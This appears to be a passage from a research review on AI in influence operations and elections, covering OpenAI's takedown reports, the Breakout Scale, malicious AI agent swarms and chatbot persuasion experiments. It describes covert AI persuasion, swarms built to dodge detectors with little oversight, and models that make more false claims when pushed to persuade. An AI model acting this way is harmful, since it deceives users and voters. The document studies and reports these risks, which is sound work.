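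Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The last condition leaves slow harms to be corrected after release, which is reasonable if somebody corrects them promptly. Instagram's effects on teenagers would not have met that condition, because they were gradual and the company could have reduced them at any time.

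## What have language models changed in influence operations and elections?

OpenAI's reports on its misuse investigations make up much of the public record of how propagandists use language models. Propagandists now use the models at almost every stage of their work, but it is much harder to establish whether this has made them more influential.

### What operators use the models for

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, covered two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one by the Israeli company STOIC. The operators used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, make cartoons and debug code (Michigan Public, 2024). None of the five operations reached many people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use*.

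By 2025 operators were using ChatGPT for office work as well as for writing posts. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation called Sneer Review, which posted short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu. The operators often generated both a post and the replies to it, to make it look as if the post had started a conversation. In one case they generated criticism of a Taiwanese game about defeating the Chinese Communist Party, then an article claiming that the game faced a widespread backlash. They also had ChatGPT write a performance review of their work, which described steps that closely matched what OpenAI saw them do on social media.

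The clearest improvement is in language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who prompted ChatGPT in Russian for English posts and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. They did not use ChatGPT for the articles on their website, one of which called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Slavic word for a traffic light. Josh Goldstein and colleagues forecast in 2023 that language models would remove this kind of mistake.

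Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that accounts tied to the Russian network Rybar used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts, but that the campaign's impact depended more on the reach of its accounts and on coordination. Operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some use different models for different tasks.

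### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company as an investigator. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) argues that while an operation is still running, outsiders can observe how far its messages travel but can't measure changes in opinion. It adds that a message has to reach a community before it can influence people there. A "breakout" happens when real users, journalists or politicians carry a message beyond the community where the operators planted it.

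| Category | How far the message travels | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | A Polish campaign in 2017 that posted 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours |
| 2 | One platform with a breakout, or several without | A pro-Chinese network on three platforms whose accounts reacted only to one another |
| 3 | Several platforms, several breakouts | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before news media reported it |
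| 4 | Traditional news media | The Los Angeles Times reproducing two tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency |
| 5 | A politician or celebrity repeats it | Donald Trump repeating a claim about Google that a Russian outlet had helped to spread |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | The leak of hacked Democratic Party emails, which led senior staff to resign |

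An operation can reach a high category without changing anyone's mind. The Internet Research Agency reached Category 6 in May 2016 by organising two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraging people to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo argues that the rating is justified because an investigator who discovered the plan beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent.

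An operation in a low category can also do serious harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but works poorly for those that aren't. An operation that frightened one dissident into silence might stay in Category 1.

### From Category 1 to Category 5

OpenAI's cases from 2026 cover most of the scale.

| Operation | Origin | Main use of ChatGPT | How far it got | Category |
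|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre campaign (June) | China | Comments and images | No meaningful spread beyond its own accounts | Not given |
| US tariffs campaign (June) | China | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (August) | Russia | Posts promoting a website | Small audiences on several platforms | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments (October) | Iran | Comments in English and Persian | Likes and views in single or double digits | 2 |
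| Bogus Bylines, articles (October) | Iran | Editing and pitching articles | About a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark (October) | Russia | Reports to superiors | News media and politicians | 5 |

In the data-centre campaign, operators in China posed as Americans and complained that AI was raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They took their material from real news reports and linked to them, so they mainly deceived readers about who they were. OpenAI published no Breakout Scale category for this campaign, but in the same report it gave Category 1 to a second Chinese operation, which attacked US tariffs and technology policy.

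Readers have reason to be careful with this case because OpenAI depends on data centres and called the campaign significant despite finding no sign that it had spread. Americans were already worried about electricity prices, and some fake accounts that drew little genuine engagement should not discredit those worries. The same operators wanted insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but ChatGPT refused to generate personal attacks on him. A measure of reach would not reflect any harm to him.

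The International Burke Institute claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, writes that the site also named at least three experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. An index of national "sovereignty" presented Russia favourably. The operation used ChatGPT only for the promotional posts and some logos. Most posts got few views, but Telegram channels connected to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

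Operations in the same category can have very different audiences. An earlier Russian operation, Stop News, also received a Category 3 rating, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. OpenAI (2025) reports that the main X account of Stop News's African brand had 172 followers.

Bogus Bylines had more success with a simple method. Its Iranian operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and emailed them to editors. Outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA. The UK-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told KJZZ that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years earlier. AI seems to have helped this operation more than any other in the table.

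Dark Clark, the first operation OpenAI has placed in Category 5, relied largely on people who did not know whom they were working for. Russian operators using the fake name Mia Clark ran a research centre for Latin America. They hired and paid local researchers and published more than 60 articles, many with original research, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. CNA reports that the staff seem to have done this work in good faith.

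In the episode that reached a politician, the operators used a forged email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine, according to Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*. The emails suggested honouring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews. At least one Peruvian school held such an event, and Polish media reported it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. If Poland had done so, the operation would have reached Category 6.

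Language models contributed little to that chain of events. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* relays OpenAI's view that AI helped both October operations write faster and more fluently, but that their methods were much like those used before AI. The operations had the most success when they fooled people who already had an audience or some authority, such as editors and head teachers.

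Operators also exaggerate their impact. The Russians asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The Iranians' internal reports used a misleading calculation of their impact on social media. Their superiors find influence as hard to measure as outside researchers do, and a model that writes convincing reports may make those superiors easier to deceive.

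### What company reports leave out

OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and these are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 100 operations use a company's models, half careless and half careful. If investigators catch 40% of the careless ones and 4% of the careful ones, they will report 20 careless operations and two careful ones. About 91% of the reported operations will then be careless, although only half of all the operations are.

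Operators who run open-weight models themselves never appear in these reports, and OpenAI notes that one Chinese strategy for covert operations emphasises such models. OpenAI could not explain why the people behind the data-centre campaign used an American model to criticise American AI.

The reports give outsiders access to operators' own accounts of what they were doing, which was rare during the 2010s. Brandt wants all AI laboratories to publish such findings regularly, as social media companies learned to do. Publication lets others check and extend the findings. After OpenAI shared what it knew about the Burke Institute, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram and found that the operators had tried to plant fabricated papers on genuine academic websites.

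### A propaganda site before and after AI

For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) downloaded nearly everything published by DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, before anyone had publicly exposed it. They therefore did not have to rely on an AI company's records. At first the site's operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. Around 20 September 2023 they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The change is easy to date because they sometimes published the model's notes along with the article. According to one note, the text favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed.

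After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. Wack and colleagues left two unusually slow months just before the switch out of this comparison; including them would have made the increase look larger. The operators could now start from mainstream articles, because the model added the slant they wanted. Coverage of crime and guns also increased, even after the researchers adjusted for news about the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

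A measure of topic diversity also rose, from 0.29 to 0.45. The measure reflects how many topics an average article mixes, so it is only indirect evidence that the site covered more subjects overall.

Wack and colleagues tested persuasion by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

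The model increased output without a detectable loss of quality, but it did not make the propaganda more persuasive. Experienced partisan writers wrote the older articles, so matching them was an achievement for a model that is now long out of date. The study cannot compare the site's output with what it would have published over the same period without AI, so other changes at the site may explain part of the increase. It also does not measure how many people read the extra articles. If Simon, Altay and Mercier are right that attention is scarce, publishing 2.4 times as many articles may have produced a much smaller increase in readers.

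Most of those articles were probably there to make the site look genuine to anyone who followed a link to it. The site's purpose was to launder over a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated that story, as did members of the US Congress, which would put it in Category 5. The steady supply of ordinary news also made exposure less damaging to the operators, who quickly built several similar sites after the BBC revealed what DC Weekly was.

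### The EU's count of incidents

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, counts incidents in which foreign actors manipulate information. EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents in 2025. Of these, 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 in 2024. Operators used AI to write and translate articles, clone voices and produce images. During Germany's 2025 election, for example, they used it to make pictures of German landscapes in ruins.

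Two years of figures are too few to show that the increase is exponential, as the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, calls it in her foreword. The EEAS warns that its sample is not representative. About 88% of the items it recorded came from X, partly because X's data is easier to obtain. Investigators may also miss AI-written text that reads naturally, so the true share could be higher than 27%.

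The count measures how common AI has become, not how much it achieves. The EEAS found that much of the AI-made material was low quality and attracted little engagement. Two prolific Russian operations used videos that an average viewer could easily recognise as fake.

Some operators may be writing to influence language models. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, suspects a Russian network called Portal Kombat of publishing huge numbers of articles in many languages so that models will absorb its claims in training. If this worked, chatbots could repeat the propaganda to people who had never visited the network's sites. The network would no longer need to attract readers, which is the hardest part of most operations.

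### The GoLaxy documents

An influence company's internal documents can show its plans, but they are also sales material. In 2025, Vanderbilt University's national security institute released an archive from GoLaxy, a state-aligned Chinese firm. Goldstein and Benson, in *The GoLaxy Documents*, present it as evidence that the firm harvests data, builds precise profiles of individuals and deploys AI-driven propaganda on a large scale. The New York Times reported that GoLaxy had gathered information on at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied building bot networks or psychological profiles.

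These claims need different kinds of proof. A file on a politician proves that the firm collected data, and a design document proves that it wanted to build a system. To prove deployment, investigators would have to trace real accounts or posts to that system, as reporters did with Team Jorge's software. Even then, they would not know whether the posts had influenced anyone.

Experience with other firms suggests that the claims in the GoLaxy archive should be neither accepted nor dismissed outright. Cambridge Analytica's parent company advertised more data than investigators later found. But when another Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write what looked like marketing material, its claims about fake social media campaigns were consistent with its online activity, according to KIOS. The archive is good evidence of what a Chinese firm believed it could build and sell, but weaker evidence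 that the system worked as described.

### Swarms of AI agents

In all these cases, people decided what to post and used AI to help produce it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect AI agents to take over much of that work. They define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms.

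They expect such swarms to have several advantages over troll farms and older bots:

- One operator could run thousands of personas, which would adapt to local conversations and periodically coordinate with a central system.
- Agents could map a social network, find vulnerable communities and tailor messages to their beliefs and slang.
- Varied photographs, writing styles and posting times would defeat detectors that look for accounts behaving suspiciously alike.
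- The swarm could test huge numbers of messages and quickly adopt the most successful ones.
- Agents could stay in a community for years, gradually changing how its members talk.

The main danger they describe is false consensus, since people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose eight of 20 commenters in a local forum support a proposal. Five fake supporters would turn that 40% minority into an apparent 52% majority. With the same level of support among 20,000 commenters, creating an apparent majority would take more than 4,000 fake accounts. A troll farm would struggle to give that many accounts distinct personalities, but a swarm might not. Swarms would therefore make the most difference in large forums, since small ones were always easy to mislead.

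Swarms could also harass a journalist with thousands of different messages that looked like spontaneous public anger. People who learned that much of what they read online was artificial might stop trusting real users, so some operators might welcome having their swarms exposed. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call these possibilities conditional. People might move to smaller communities or rely more on professional journalism, and platforms would have a commercial reason to act if users began to leave.

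In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous AI swarms are running influence operations at scale. Small open-weight models on ordinary hardware can already write political posts for invented personas more cheaply, but nobody has tested them in a coordinated campaign outside the laboratory. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and access to platforms while AI supplies volume and translation.

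A successful swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. However, the internal reports that OpenAI obtained in 2026 describe offices full of people, and a state with a working swarm would have less need for such a large staff. The Russian operation Doppelgänger, active in October 2026, also followed the older pattern. It used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to spread more than 150,000 posts.

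### The elections of 2024

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected deepfakes to disrupt them. In January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary, which Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Campaigns in Taiwan, India and Indonesia also featured deepfakes.

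Meta said that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and concluded that about half were not meant to deceive anyone. Some campaigns used the technology openly, for example to translate a candidate's speeches. These figures support Simon and Altay's view that fears about AI's effect on elections were exaggerated, although Meta's figure leaves out any fakes that nobody reported or recognised.

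The most dramatic election case of 2024, in Romania, involved technology older than language models. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23%. Declassified intelligence documents described around 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments to influencers who promoted him. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI.

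The documents mainly described a network of coordinated accounts, paid influencers and a recommender system that rewarded the resulting activity. These were the narrow tools of the 2010s. The origin of the activity was also less clear than early reports of a Russian operation suggested. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that tax investigators had traced payment for one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a rival then in government. The party denied intending to help him.

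Nobody has established how many votes the TikTok campaign won. The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, but George Simion, another nationalist who had taken up his cause, won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. That result suggests that many Romanians already wanted a nationalist candidate, though TikTok may still have determined which one they heard about.

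The court could reasonably object to hidden funding without proving that it changed the result. Spending rules exist partly because nobody can measure such effects. But cancelling a vote is an extreme remedy, and it can itself make people distrust elections.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale in 2026. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-made ads. Their sponsors, mostly Republican, had spent over $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in total spending on AI-made ads in 2024.

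One video showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won, and their party won nationally by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted. Researchers and strategists thought many of the advertisements were too absurd to believe and may have struck voters as manipulative.

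Foreign operations also seemed to achieve little. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups on X got most of their attention from accounts in their own circles. US intelligence agencies saw attempts by Russia, Iran and others but considered them minimal overall. But some operations may not have come to light, and the government had cut back its election protection teams in 2025.

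### Why election results are weak evidence about persuasion

SKEMA Publika's *Maps without destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can rigorously assess digital influence only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without it. Romania's surprising election result persuaded many people that online manipulation works, and the unsurprising American result suggested that it fails, but neither inference makes this comparison.

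The effect of AI-made advertisements can be measured against having no advertisements or against having ordinary filmed ones. Suppose a candidate who used AI-made advertisements loses with 46% of the vote, but would have received 45% with no advertisements and 46.5% with filmed ones. The AI-made advertisements gained her one percentage point, half a point less than filmed ones would have. The published result doesn't show either effect, because she could also have received 46% if the advertisements had done nothing or lost her votes.

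Comparing races doesn't easily solve the problem, because campaigns choose where to spend. If a party runs its most aggressive advertisements in races it is losing, the advertisements will seem to cause defeats. In 2026 most of the sponsors were also on the side that lost ground nationally, and that swing would hide any modest benefit from the advertisements.

Simon and Altay test for a large effect by comparing polls with election results. A gap between them can reveal such an effect but not its cause. Romania had a gap, and hidden support for Georgescu, late decisions by voters and the TikTok campaign could all have contributed to it. The United States had no large gap, which is evidence against a large effect but does not rule out a smaller one.

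A party could test whether AI-made advertisements affect votes by randomly assigning areas to see an AI-made advertisement, a filmed one with the same message, or neither, then comparing the results. A comparison from one election would still miss slower effects. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that the greater threat may be a gradual loss of trust in institutions, partly because fakes make it easier to dismiss real evidence as invented.

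## Does persuasion grow with the power of the model?

Researchers can measure AI's effect on opinion far more cleanly in experiments than in elections, because they can randomly assign who talks to a persuasive chatbot. By 2026, such experiments had found that AI could out-persuade champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversation. Larger models tend to be more persuasive, but a model's training and how much it writes matter at least as much as its size.

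### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, a participant rates a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), chats by text with a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and then rates it again. A control group chats about a nonpolitical topic. If the participants who discussed the statement average 58 afterwards and the control group averages 46, the effect is 12 percentage points. The average doesn't show whether everyone changed their ratings a little or a few people changed theirs a lot.

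Other researchers measure the share of people who agree with the statement, however weakly. On this measure, a move from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as much as a move from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so modest changes of opinion can produce a large effect. A 20-point effect on this measure is not necessarily bigger than a 12-point effect on the 0–100 scale.

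Models released up to early 2025 were roughly as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people.

### Size, training and facts

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest investigation of what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction in the United States.

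Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same training in conversation to isolate the effect of size. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to build a model added about 1.8 points of persuasion among these models and 1.6 across all the models. Size had no reliable effect among models that companies had finished with their own methods. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, a company would need roughly 160 times as much computing to gain that much from size alone.

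The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the open models' persuasive effect, but only about 0.6 points to that of the companies' own models. It raised one small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader without any company's permission.

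Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. Giving a model the participant's existing opinion, and in some versions their age, politics and other details, added 0.4 points on average. The researchers did not test personality profiles of the kind Cambridge Analytica sold, but their result gives little reason to expect that such profiles would help much.

The most persuasive of eight strategies was to supply facts and evidence. Models given that instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that work for human canvassers did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

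### Persuasion and accuracy

Many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check more than 466,000 of them, and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate overall. The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

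The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, chatbots made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

Falsehoods do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce more evidence may run out of good evidence.

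The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy also comes from pushing a model to persuade, rather than from its power. Among the models with identical training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. But a company that rewarded a model for changing minds would probably make it less truthful, even without asking it to lie, because changing minds is a proxy objective that doesn't measure truth.

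### Voters in three countries

People may hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about individual policies. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models on supporters of rival candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

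Conversations with AI chatbots about policy moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. In Canada and Poland the effects reached 10 points. About one in ten participants there changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). The effect may have been smaller in the United States because voters already knew a lot about both candidates, especially Trump.

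About a third of the American effect remained after a month. Models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. David Rand, a senior author, thinks the models were reproducing inaccuracies in their training data. If so, a campaign could mislead voters even with a chatbot it had told to be truthful.

Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not occur in real politics, because participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them. Knowing this could have put them on their guard, but they had also agreed to listen by taking part.

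### Against campaign advertisements

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two versions of Anthropic's Claude were no more persuasive than videos made by people, including real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and got a different result. Conversations with the models raised the share who thought undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement lasting up to a minute.

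That was their only direct comparison with an advertisement. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the planned advertisement against a higher minimum wage. The researchers therefore compared the models' 13.6-point effect on that issue with an estimate of 5.9 points, which they adapted from their 2025 experiments. Their second experiment included no advertisement.

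The same lab used similar methods both times, so its results are some of the best evidence that newer models persuade better. However, the newer chatbots wrote a median of 614 and 757 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the second of the 2025 experiments. The instructions had changed too, so the models' greater ability may explain only part of the gain.

General ability was also a poor predictor of how persuasive a model would be. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok 4 the least, although Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a difficult test of expert knowledge.

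These experiments also cast doubt on the advice to use facts. Telling models to rely on information gave no overall advantage. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those in which the chatbot urged a specific action, such as calling a representative, were much more persuasive. This does not prove that urging action works, since a chatbot may do it mainly with people who already seem convinced.

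### Against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who had a record of persuading others. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations without being told whether their partner was a person. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

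| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No debater or online worker had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

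The AI's lead came from how much it could write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Over a typical conversation in the second experiment, the AI wrote about 1,900 words and a coached debater about 280. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

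The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The chat software also prevented people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, so real campaigners with good answers on file might do better. AI might lose much of its advantage in speech, because nobody can take in 300 spoken words in a second.

These results suggest that AI became only modestly more persuasive over the period. Using the same strategy of supplying information, AI moved opinions by 10.6 points in the experiments that ended in May 2025 and by 13.9 points in the first two experiments against expert persuaders, which began that October. Some of this difference may come from the choice of issues. A model could still become more persuasive within the same number of words, and it would then beat human persuaders even when limited to human speed.

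Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied to them was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on audiences.

### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence, so AI's effect was more than three times as large.

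Conversations with AI models can also get people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign that only wanted to mobilise its own side might therefore gain a lot from AI without changing anyone's mind,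 and most persuasion experiments would not detect this effect.

Companies could use the same abilities to sell things. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose one of five books. Between 22% and 61% picked a sponsored one, depending on the experimental condition, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

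Nearly all of these experiments paid people for their attention, which campaigns can rarely do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

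Eight weeks of stealth persuasion changed support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

This is the strongest evidence so far that laboratory results do not carry over directly to real-world use. But the chatbot in the experiment waited for users to raise the subject. One that brought up politics first might have had more effect, but with a greater risk of discovery. The experiment also covered only one policy, and people may discuss other subjects with a chatbot more often.

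The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. The human persuaders' effect on opinions had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Fading matters less to a campaign that can hold its conversations in the week before a vote.

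### The cost of reaching people

A campaign has to get a voter's attention before it can persuade them. Some American campaigns in 2026 used AI to hold conversations by text message. One Democratic firm told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, and about 1.2% of them, or 35,000, led to conversations. For a candidate in West Virginia, the rate was 1.7%. The firm said 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for at least an hour, so some of the few people who reply may engage deeply.

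Suppose a campaign texts a million voters about a policy, 1.2% of them talk to its chatbot, and the conversation raises their support by 5 points a month later, as in the 2025 experiment on immigration by Chen, Kalla and colleagues. The table compares this with some alternatives. The last row assumes that all million voters already use a chatbot whose owner has secretly made it argue for the policy, and that this has the 1-point effect Kalla measured.

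| Assumption | People who talk to the chatbot | Extra supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages, 1.2% reply | 12,000 | 600 |
| A model twice as persuasive | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| Four times the reply rate | 48,000 | 2,400 |
| A chatbot everyone already uses | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The weakest persuader in the table wins the most supporters because it reaches everyone. This fits the argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas persuasiveness rarely varies that much. The last row is also the least certain, because if Kalla's three groups were similar in size, each had only about 1,050 people, and chance could account for much of a 1-point difference. Measuring support for a policy is also different from measuring votes.

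Estimates of the cost of persuading a voter depend heavily on how much of a laboratory effect survives in the real world. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with advertisements. They assumed that showing an advertisement once costs 5 cents and that only 1% of its 5-point laboratory effect survives in the real world, so it takes 2,000 showings to persuade one voter. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect. When they recruited people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, without paying them to take part, each conversation cost $3.68, which gives $74 per persuaded voter with a 5-point effect.

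The 1% was the lowest estimate from the dozen experts consulted, and the median was 14%. At the median, an advertisement persuades about one viewer in 143, and the cost falls to about $7 per voter persuaded. A chatbot at $3.68 a conversation would need a lasting effect of more than 50 percentage points to match that. Changing this one guess reverses the ranking, so the study does not establish that chatbots are cheaper. Some difference in the discount is still reasonable, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to start.

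### Rivals with the same tools

The experiments also gave each participant only one persuader at a time. In an election, the other side would have chatbots too. If both campaigns in the example texted the same million voters and won 600 supporters each, neither would gain overall, although voters might hear twice as many inaccurate claims. To gain an advantage, a campaign would need better models, better access to voters or fewer scruples.

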